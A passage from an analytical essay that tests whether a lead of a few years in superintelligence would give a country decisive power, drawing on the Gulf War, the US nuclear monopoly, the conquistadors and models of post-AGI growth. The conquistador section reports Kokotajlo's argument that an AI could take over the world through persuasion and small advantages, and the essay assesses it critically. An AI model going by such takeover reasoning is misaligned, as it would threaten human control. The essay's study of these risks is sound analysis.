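The best defence of the analogy is that a superintelligence lead might open a gap so wide that the enemy's skill stops mattering. Biddle allows for this. He accepts that "gross inferiority" would have disabled the Iraqis in any period, and doesn't believe that an Iraqi army with the weapons of 2091 would lose to an American one with those of 1991. *Victory Misunderstood* also concedes that future weapons could change battle in ways that invalidate its conclusions.

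His simulation supports this. When the simulated Americans had all their real advantages, they lost hardly any more vehicles if the Iraqis made only one of their two mistakes. Biddle concludes that the better the attacker's technology, the closer to perfect the defence has to be. Against sufficiently advanced weapons, every army might count as incompetent. Defences that worked in 1991 would also stop working. A dug-in tank is hidden from another tank's thermal sight but not from a drone overhead, as crews in Ukraine have learned.

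Superintelligence might supply the skill too. If it could plan operations, coordinate artillery with tanks and aim better than a trained gunner, the leader would not need years of training to use its new weapons well. It would have both the technology and the skill that Biddle says the coalition needed, and human commanders on the other side would still make mistakes. This seems to me a stronger argument than any in Aschenbrenner's comparison with 1991, although it assumes that AI can handle the confusion of a real battle as well as it handles a simulated one.

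But the argument depends on a much wider technological gap than the one in the Gulf War. Even a three-year lead, with weapons research running ten times faster than today, would produce only about the gap Aschenbrenner thinks existed in 1991, when Iraqi mistakes still mattered greatly. If research ran much faster than that, enemy skill might well matter little, but the Gulf War did not test a gap that wide.

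## What other technological leads brought

The Gulf War is a single case. Aschenbrenner thinks nuclear weapons are the only technology that might compare with superintelligence. The United States was the only country that had them for four years, which is longer than any lead he discusses.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. Between the two tests, the American arsenal was tiny at first and grew slowly, according to figures the US government later released.

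| Middle of | American bombs | What the Soviet Union did that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | Withdrew its troops from Iran; rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy |
| 1947 | 13 | Refused Marshall Plan aid and made its Eastern European allies refuse it |
| 1948 | 50 | Backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia; blockaded West Berlin |
| 1949 | About 170 | Lifted the blockade; tested an atomic bomb |

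Even the 50 bombs of 1948 were far from ready for use. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified military records that all of them were in pieces, that putting one together took 39 men more than two days, and that only about thirty bombers, all B-29s, could carry them. The B-29s could not reach most Soviet cities and return without bases in other countries.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the war plan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It also concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe.

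American leaders hoped the atomic bomb would bring concessions. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. A 1946 plan for international control of atomic weapons would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were working, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to stop it from ever having a bomb. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept the blockade going for eleven months and lifted it only after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

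The Soviet withdrawal from Iran looks more like a success for the American nuclear monopoly, but historians have found no record of the ultimatum that Truman later claimed had forced it. The bomb may also have discouraged Stalin from shooting down planes in the Berlin airlift or invading Western Europe. The monopoly seems to have been of little use for extracting concessions, and its value as a deterrent is hard to judge because nobody knows whether Stalin would have done either of these things without it.

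Using the bomb to disarm the Soviet Union would have meant starting another world war. Some people, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten war while only the United States had the bomb. Truman's government never adopted the idea, and by 1947 it had cut the armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million. It also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In mid-1949 the CIA's best guess for the first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953.

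Stalin treated the American lead as an emergency and ordered an all-out bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Mateusz, a researcher at the AI policy group Convergence Analysis, cites this to warn that an American race to superintelligence could push China into a race it might not otherwise enter.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner offers a possible answer to these precedents by comparing AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb. He calls the atomic bomb "perhaps overrated", because hundreds of ordinary bombers had already done comparable damage to Tokyo. The hydrogen bomb, which came seven years later and was about a thousand times more powerful, could destroy a whole country.

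But the United States also had a lead in hydrogen bombs. It ran its first full test in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some hydrogen fuel in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts, which is close to the range Aschenbrenner has in mind. This lead did not make the Soviet Union submit either, partly because it already had atomic bombs.

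Superintelligence might help a country build its next system faster and improve its submarines, radars and factories, which the atomic bomb did not do. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore good evidence that a country does not submit just because its rival has a terrifying new weapon, but weaker evidence about the effects of a lead in every technology at once.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

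Aschenbrenner also cites three conquests from the early 1500s to argue that whoever controlled superintelligence could overthrow the American government. Hernán Cortés and about 500 Spaniards conquered the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro and about 300 conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque and about 1,000 Portuguese "conquered the Indian Ocean". He attributes these victories to better technology and more cunning in strategy and diplomacy.

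Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had already made the same argument at greater length in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argued that a small group can conquer a much larger one without starting out richer or stronger, so an AI might take over the world without godlike inventions.

His account of Cortés shows how the advantages worked together. Cortés landed in 1519, gathered allies on his way to the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. He then marched back to the coast, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520. When he returned in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors.

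Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, because he thinks they would have lacked the Europeans' experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa. They knew when they could break a promise and which groups they could turn against each other, while the rulers they met had never faced anyone like them.

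In the final assault on the Aztecs, the local warriors fighting alongside the Spaniards outnumbered them by at least eighty to one. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state with its own long-running war against the Aztecs. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall treats the story of a handful of adventurers defeating an empire as a myth, and stresses local allies, disease and divisions among the peoples the Spanish fought. The Spanish had good reasons to tell the story differently. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that their letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war, and much of what later readers know comes from these accounts.

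Disease is the other main objection. In reply to Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases had wrecked both empires before technology or strategy could matter much. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his successor, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, even where African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

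Kokotajlo first accepted part of this and limited his claim to times of "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again reported that the reading had not changed his overall view. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without help from a plague or civil war, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

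Afonso, by contrast, set out to control strategic ports, and he took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz. His attack on Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, so Muslim merchants could still send spices to Europe by the old route. The great land empires of Asia carried on much as before. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans did well in Asia in this period partly because the strongest Asian rulers cared little about the sea, and because Europeans deferred to them on land.

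Portugal's case is the furthest from the popular story, and it also had the smallest technological gap. Its lead over its enemies in ships and guns was perhaps 20 or 30 years, and it won a chain of ports. Spain's advantage over the Aztecs and Incas included steel, horses and gunpowder, and people in Eurasia had been working iron for well over two thousand years, so those conquests don't show what a lead of 20 or 30 years does.

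The conquistadors had some bad failures, though Kokotajlo defends his choice of cases by saying they did not have many. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés had defeated on the coast, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survivors reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto, who had served under Pizarro, tried the same tactic of seizing local rulers. He led more than 600 men through what is now the American South from 1539, died on the way, and conquered nothing. These men had the same weapons and experience as the famous conquerors, but they did not find an empire with one ruler to capture and many resentful subjects to recruit.

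The conquests support a narrower conclusion than Aschenbrenner draws. A small force with modest technical advantages can bring down an already divided state if it persuades a large part of the population to fight for it. Superintelligence might be very good at such persuasion. But the argument then depends more on persuasion than on weapons, and it provides little evidence about how a united country with a modern army would fare.

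### How many years of lead is enough?

A year earlier, Kokotajlo (2019) had tried to estimate the necessary lead directly in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could still pull far ahead, though many people took the forecast to mean that none could. His reasoning had three steps.

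1. On several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. A 30-year lead would therefore have been enough.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would do the same job.
3. A well-funded project could keep its discoveries secret for that long. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

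He supported the first step by pointing out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that a fighter plane would beat any number of planes from 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He also imagined sending all of 1939 Germany back to 1910. This thought experiment is a guess about fights that never took place, and it gives more weight to weapons than to supplies. Germany imported most of its oil in 1939, and the world produced little oil in 1910.

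Colonial wars give a rough real-world test. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 11,000 of its enemies and lost about 50 men, an even more lopsided result than the Gulf War's. Two years earlier, Ethiopia had destroyed an Italian army at Adwa. Ethiopia had bought large numbers of modern rifles from Europeans, which had already partly closed the kind of weapons gap that made Omdurman possible.

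Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the third step himself. In early 2021 he published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), in which he recommended against including his own post in a collection of the year's best. He had confused two measures of a lead: the number of discoveries the leader has and its rival lacks, and the time the rival would need to make them.

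Suppose the leader has secrets that would take its rival three years to match at the ordinary pace of research. If the rival's research speeds up tenfold, the same secrets keep it behind for less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need ten times as many secrets. Kokotajlo compares the two sides to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the time between them stays the same.

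That holds if each side makes all its own discoveries and keeps them. If the leader makes only a tenth of its discoveries in-house and takes the rest from public research, most of its acceleration comes from work that speeds up both sides equally, and its lead in calendar time shrinks a great deal. Kokotajlo concluded that this effect works strongly and automatically against a decisive advantage wherever progress is spread among many groups, and that his original argument nearly supported the opposite of his claim.

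The correction also changes the earlier arithmetic on leads, which assumed that the rival makes only ordinary progress until it has its own superintelligence. A rival two years behind would probably progress faster than that with its weaker AI. If that AI made its weapons research five times faster while the leader's ran ten times faster, a two-year lead would open a gap of 10 years of ordinary progress, compared with 18 if the rival had no such help.

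Still, the correction does not rule out a decisive lead. Kokotajlo stood by his first two steps, and thought that one company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably be enough. Christiano had agreed in the original discussion that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. His doubts were about companies, and Aschenbrenner is writing about countries, so their views are closer than the argument about secrets might suggest.

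### How long first movers keep their edge

Political scientists have studied how far a rival can copy the leader. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains the spread of military innovations by how much money they require and how far an armed force must reorganise to use them, including whose careers and habits it must disrupt.

Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but needed relatively little reorganisation, so rich rivals could copy them and the first mover's advantage was brief. Aircraft carriers needed both money and a new way of running a navy. Britain built the first true carrier at the end of the First World War, but Japan and the United States worked out how to strike with many carriers together. The lasting advantage went to the United States, which has led in carriers since the Second World War. The Soviet Union never built a comparable fleet.

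Horowitz's approach improves on the conquistador argument by including countries that tried and failed to adopt an innovation, as well as those that never tried. His theory suggests that a lead in superintelligence would be short if catching up mainly means buying chips and electricity, and longer if it means rebuilding an army around the new machines. In the second case, the first country to develop superintelligence would not necessarily be the one that rebuilds its army well.

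Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) is more optimistic for leaders. It argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them is far harder than it was a century ago. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, Germany launched its own version two years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, but China's attempt to match it, the J-20, did not enter service until 2017, despite extensive Chinese spying on American aircraft programmes. Early J-20s flew with Russian-designed engines because China's own were not good enough.

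Much of what engineers know lies in their experience of solving thousands of small problems together, and in the factories and suppliers around them, rather than in blueprints. Even a rival that steals every design might therefore take years to build the weapon, which helps the leader. Theft would narrow the technological gap only for a rival with very advanced industry.

Superintelligence could weaken the argument that stolen designs are slow to copy. A rival a year or two behind would have AI engineers, perhaps good enough to work out from the designs what the original engineers had learned by trial and error. Copying would then be slow mainly where it depends on physical things such as furnaces, machine tools and test flights. Nobody has evidence on how much AI engineers would speed up copying, since people did the copying in the F-22 case.

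In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding focuses on the spread of technology, rather than its invention, as a source of economic power. He disputes the common view, which the historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularise, that the country that first dominates the key new industries becomes the leading economy. The IMF's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), a review of the book, sets out his main cases.

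Britain's cotton output surged after new spinning machines arrived, but textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity and income. Ding attributes that growth to the spread of machinery and the factory system across many industries. Electricity also spread slowly in the United States, where factories were not widely electrified until decades after the electrical generator of 1871. Japan led in several advanced technologies in the 1980s, but its economy did not overtake America's.

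If AI follows this pattern, a country that reaches superintelligence two years early but adopts it slowly could lose economically to one that adopts it widely, though the leader might well be the better adopter too. Ding's evidence comes from a few industrial revolutions in which people had to learn each new technology and rebuild their workplaces around it. Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" would need less of that, because an AI able to do a whole job could fit into a company much as a new employee does.

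### Winning a war and ruling afterwards

A leader that gained an overwhelming military advantage would still have to use it to get what it wanted, and the American record since 2001 shows how hard that can be. The Taliban lost Kabul within six weeks of the first American bombs in 2001, and Baghdad fell within three weeks of the invasion in 2003. But the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, and Iraq never became the stable ally its invaders had planned for.

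Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the United States did not fail in these countries for lack of military capacity. He doubts that better AI would change much, because even a perfectly worded message would not persuade people to act against their core interests. People who suspected that the occupier's messages came from a machine might resist even harder. He also argues that, because nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons, even a true nuclear monopoly might not settle everyday disputes in the owner's favour. This fits what happened between 1945 and 1949.

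Mateusz adds Vietnam to the list, along with a more extreme case, North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. Its few inhabitants use Stone Age technology and have driven off nearly everyone who has tried to make contact. As he partly concedes, this does not show much about power, because outsiders have little to gain from the island and have mostly chosen to leave its people alone. But it does show that the stronger side is often limited by what it is willing to do. Mateusz describes this limit as acceptable moral cost, and a leader with fewer scruples would be less constrained.

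Some occupations have succeeded, though the usual examples, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, are all failures. The United States and its allies remade the governments of West Germany and Japan after 1945, and both became stable democracies and lasting allies. Both countries had been totally defeated, had large occupying forces, and feared the Soviet Union more than their occupiers. Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq were distant wars that the American public came to think were not worth fighting. The stakes in a rivalry over superintelligence could be closer to those of 1945. Robots could also take over the patrols and guard duties in which soldiers are killed, which would remove one of the main reasons occupying powers leave.

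The leader could leave its rival's government in place and only make it give up its dangerous weapons and stop work on its own superintelligence. The Gulf War is a close precedent, because the ceasefire required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. UN inspectors destroyed most of what Iraq had, but Saddam Hussein obstructed them, and the United States could never be sure that they had found everything. Twelve years after its one-sided victory, the United States invaded Iraq to remove the weapons it believed were left, and found no stockpiles.

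## Models of economic and industrial growth after AGI

A country that led in superintelligence might never need to fight if its economy grew so large that no rival could match what it built. If two countries start with economies of equal size, and one grows at Aschenbrenner's figure of 30% a year while the other stays at 3%, the first economy will be about ten times as large after ten years.

For that to happen, the rival has to go ten years without AGI, far longer than the lead Aschenbrenner has in mind. If the rival starts its own boom two years after the leader and then also grows by 30% a year, the leader's economy ends up about 1.6 times as large as the rival's and stays there. The American economy is already about that much larger than China's at market exchange rates.

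A short formula gives the final ratio:

ratio = (leader's yearly growth factor ÷ rival's yearly growth factor while it waits)^(lead in years)

If the leader's economy grows by 30% a year and the rival's by 3%, a two-year lead multiplies the ratio of the leader's output to the rival's by (1.30 ÷ 1.03)², or about 1.6. The table below assumes throughout that the rival grows by 3% a year during the lead.

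| Leader's output after AGI | Ratio after a 1-year lead | 2-year lead | 3-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 30% a year | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Doubles every two years | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Doubles every year | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Doubles every six months | 3.9 | 15 | 59 |

The same rule applies to robots. If the leader's stock doubles every year and the rival's doesn't grow, a two-year lead gives the leader four times as many robots.

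China and the United States, the two likely rivals, make about 28% and 17% of the world's manufactured goods by value, so China begins with roughly 1.65 times the American output. At 30% annual growth, a two-year American lead would only bring the United States level with China. If output doubled every year, the same lead would give the United States a little over twice China's output. China also had about two million industrial robots at work in 2024, roughly five times the American number, and the United States would need more than two years of annual doubling to match it. A two-year Chinese lead with annual doubling would leave China with more than six times American output.

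### Growth that keeps speeding up

At a steady growth rate, a two-year lead keeps the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's constant, because output doubles the same number of times in any two years. But if growth is superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, output doubles more times in each two-year period than in the one before, so the ratio keeps widening.

Tom Davidson's central argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) is that accelerating growth can turn a modest economic lead into a much larger one. He considers two countries, one with an economy 50% larger than the other's. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the larger one is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the smaller one stays 14 years behind. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the larger economy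 is 128 times the size of the smaller.

He expects acceleration because AGI would remove a limit on growth. Today a country can spend its output on more machines but cannot buy more workers than it has. With AI and robots it could turn output into labour, which makes more output, which buys more labour. For his charts he uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate under this equation is always k times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. At the moment when the larger country's output becomes infinite, a rival that started at two-thirds of its size has only tripled. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation can describe only a stretch of history, and how long that stretch lasts matters a great deal. Davidson says himself that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

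### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Davidson's basic argument treats each country as self-contained, so the largest economy leaves the others behind. He then works through four objections.

Countries that trade benefit from each other's growth, so the largest trading bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and the other 75% could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

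Davidson thinks the lead in AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 72%. The comparison is weak, because Britain started from 1% and took four centuries. His better candidate is the United States together with the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, which by his figures already produce slightly more than half of the world's output.

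No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, along with suppliers in many other countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. This assumes that losing trade hurts both sides equally. Without ASML, the American economy might suffer more than that, at least in chipmaking, the industry that matters most to its lead.

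Davidson takes the objection about diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries, most seriously. Copying is easier than inventing, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. Rivals could learn from AI systems the leader sells access to, and take apart any robot or chip that reaches them.

He also thinks a leader would find it hard to keep its technology at home. An American superintelligence would need factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. American companies would compete to sell their AI's services to, say, German manufacturers, whose workers and machines would then build the new robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that make the United States richer, and risk losing the business to Chinese AI companies.

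Finally, a bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a precedent that could divide it. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from splitting off.

So the leader needs more than half of world output, a willingness to lose income for a while, enough internal coordination to hold to the plan, and a serious effort to keep its technology from spreading. Davidson thinks this could happen if American allies extend today's limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power in one country and uses obedient AI to run it. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would stop the United States or its bloc from passing 90% of world output.

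Davidson's second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet, mainly in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have an enormous economy. If countries took space resources in proportion to their output, a leader with 60% of world output would get 60% of them, and its share would not grow. But a leader that had already reached 90% would keep that share permanently. Without space, it would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would catch up. He leaves open whether the first country into space could take nearly all the resources there.

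### Replies to Davidson

In the comments on the essay, Kokotajlo rejected the diffusion objection. He argued that human engineers copy products at human speed, so if the leader's economy runs a hundred times faster than today's, its products will be obsolete before anyone abroad can copy them. Spying would also yield little, because hardly any humans would know the secrets of a laboratory staffed by AI. At that speed, a six-month lead equals fifty years of ordinary progress, and he thought even a small country with such a lead could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

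Davidson answered that rivals would have AI engineers too, so copying would speed up about as much as design. The two then found they were picturing different situations. Davidson was picturing rivals with AI nearly as good as the leader's, especially after rapid software improvement levels off, while Kokotajlo was picturing rivals whose AI was still far weaker and a leader that would use the time to sabotage them.

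Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about companies like ASML. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the second AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could hack ASML, hire away its staff or buy from its suppliers. Davidson doubted that this would be quick, since building ASML's factories took many years of its suppliers' output.

The exchange moved Davidson a little, but he still doesn't expect a leader to outgrow the world. He agreed that a leader could do so if it held more than half of all useful machinery and buildings within about six months of the end of the software boom, though he found it hard to say whether that stock could double every three months or faster so soon. In his own calculation for a single company, one that starts with $1 trillion of machines and factories, against $400 trillion in the rest of the world,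 has to double them every month for nine months to get ahead.

His essay does not cover military force, so it leaves the link between wealth and domination unexplained. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote to him that the United States cannot dominate Russia or North Korea, because both have nuclear weapons, even though its economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's.

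In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that having twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The figure probably comes from the time output now takes to double, but a larger economy does not necessarily have more advanced technology. In 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's, but American weapons were not 30 years ahead.

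### How robots could multiply

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how the physical economy might grow very fast. They expect this industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to make the first few million good robots. Robot technology also improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

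In the first of their three stages, which Aschenbrenner also expects, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could multiply physical output by about ten. Ordinary workers would become as productive as the best (a gain of about twofold), ordinary firms would be run as well as the top ones (about threefold), and office workers who had lost their jobs would move into manual work (about twofold).

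In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories copies itself as a whole, with some making parts for the machines that make parts for others, so no single robot has to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things atom by atom. Small machines can copy themselves faster, as bacteria do.

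The tenfold gain in the first stage matters a lot for a short lead because the leader could have it without waiting for new factories, but the estimate is probably too high. In US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more per unit of input than the average plant, and only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could fix, such as management and research spending. On those figures, better management adds less than a fifth, whereas Davidson and Hadshar attribute a threefold gain to it. Former office workers would also need tools and machines. A gain of three to five times looks more plausible than ten, and even that assumes workers follow instructions well.

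For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that build their own factories without human help, using today's physical technology. Their main estimate is that the number of robots would double in about a year, although in one appendix they settle on "a few years". They give several reasons to expect the shorter time. People would help at first, existing factories could switch to making robots, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled roughly every two years when demand was high.

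*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates faster growth, based on the financial returns on robots. A robot that replaces a worker on $50,000 a year, and works far longer hours, might earn its owner $250,000 a year. If owners spend this on more robots, the number of robots could double in months. This shows how eager investors would be to buy robots, but factories, power stations and mines also have to grow, and they pay for themselves much more slowly.

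Growth then speeds up as robots get cheaper to make. If a robot takes half as much work to build, the robot population grows twice as fast. Most goods get cheaper to make with experience, and Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times output must double before costs halve. The estimate is about three doublings for the American economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips. They expect between one and five for robots.

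If the number of robots first doubles in a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. A leader with a two-year lead has four times as many robots as its rival after three years, 11 times as many after four and a half years, and 45 times as many nine months later. The gap widens as Davidson's argument requires, but only after several years, and only if the rival has to gain its own experience. A rival that copied the leader's cheaper robot designs would close much of the gap.

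To estimate how fast growth might eventually become, Davidson and Hadshar look to biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days. They also estimate that there is room for about 100 trillion robots, by dividing 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth by the power a human body uses. Extending the cost trends to that many robots gives doubling times ranging from a few days to less than a second. A doubling time under a second is absurd, and Davidson and Hadshar note that some other kind of machinery with a slower learning curve could limit overall growth.

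### An estimate from the accounts of American industry

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. The estimate uses the 2017 American input-output tables, which are government records of what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and American war planners later used it to work out how quickly industry could mobilise.

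Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that growth is limited today because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If the economy could also build its workers, it could reinvest nearly all its output in growth. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

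Binder finds that output would double roughly every year with no new technology apart from the AI and robots. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds complications one at a time. The figures below assume that plants run around the clock, as in wartime.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 11 months |
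| Mining and fossil fuels become costlier | 12 months |
| Factories take time to build | 14 months |
| People also consume part of the output | 26 months |

The last row matters most for a contest between countries. Suppose two equal countries can each double their output in about 10 months by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces twice as much as the other. That difference cancels a good part of a short lead. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Holding down consumption would be one way to do it.

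Binder writes in his magazine article that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. In the tables of his technical series, however, making robots ten times as expensive and using ten times as much computing per worker lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 in round-the-clock operation.

In an economy growing at this pace, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the United States today, and construction would make up nearly a fifth. The second part of the series, on how the United States might make this transition, is the most relevant to a lead of one to three years. Energy output, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, cannot double in the first two years after full automation, even if the country reinvests everything. With half of output reinvested and a six-month construction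 delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

His article's claim that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production" is true once the economy is doubling every year, but not during the transition. On the transition figures, a leader two years ahead would have about twice its original energy output after 4.3 years, when its rival's had risen by less than that. At the second doubling, the leader would produce a little under twice as much energy as an otherwise equal rival. Output of machinery and metals grows much faster, doubling within months, because the country makes so little of them to begin with. Weapons are made mostly of machinery, metal and electronics, so a leader that cared only about weapons could pull ahead sooner than the energy figures suggest.

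The third part of the series lets production methods change. Much of today's industry exists to serve or replace human workers, including offices, payroll departments and expensive labour-saving machines. With robot labour almost free, a 1947 steel mill that employed fifty people might be a better design than a modern one with five workers and far more equipment. Combining such changes gives a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder calls this part a "grab bag" of uncertain effects. Construction time also matters more as growth speeds up, because making a factory more productive hardly helps if it takes longer to build than the economy takes to double.

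### An estimate from factories and parts

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and that ordinary engineers and managers then build them as quickly as they can. Their scenario leaves out superintelligence and, for the most part, robots that build robots.

The world made an estimated 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

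Past emergencies show how much demand can speed up production. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still took four years to build. Shell production in the United States and Europe grew only 1.7-fold a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. From cases like these, Denain and Rivière estimate that production of drones and robotic arms could double every 10 to 16 months in an emergency.

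Industrial growth would start with new factories. The fastest Chinese projects take 6 to 9 months and comparable Western ones take two years or more, though American carmakers have converted existing plants in 6 to 10 months. A 15-month head start in construction would offset more than half of a two-year American lead, and if output doubles every year, what China can make would more than double in that time.

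Parts are the other limit. Denain and Rivière compare the parts needed for a humanoid robot with world production. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarce part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Each humanoid uses 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, the world could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. Reducer makers don't need clean rooms, as chip makers do, and under heavy demand they could expand 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

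If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. About 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas could make 10 million a year.

| Estimate | What doubles | How fast | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots | About a year, then faster | Robots, directed by AI |
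| Binder, mature economy | All physical output | About a year, or two with consumption | Robots, using 2017 methods |
| Binder, transition | Energy output | About four years, then two | The same, starting from today's economy |
| Binder, new methods | All physical output | Four to eight months | Robots, with redesigned production |
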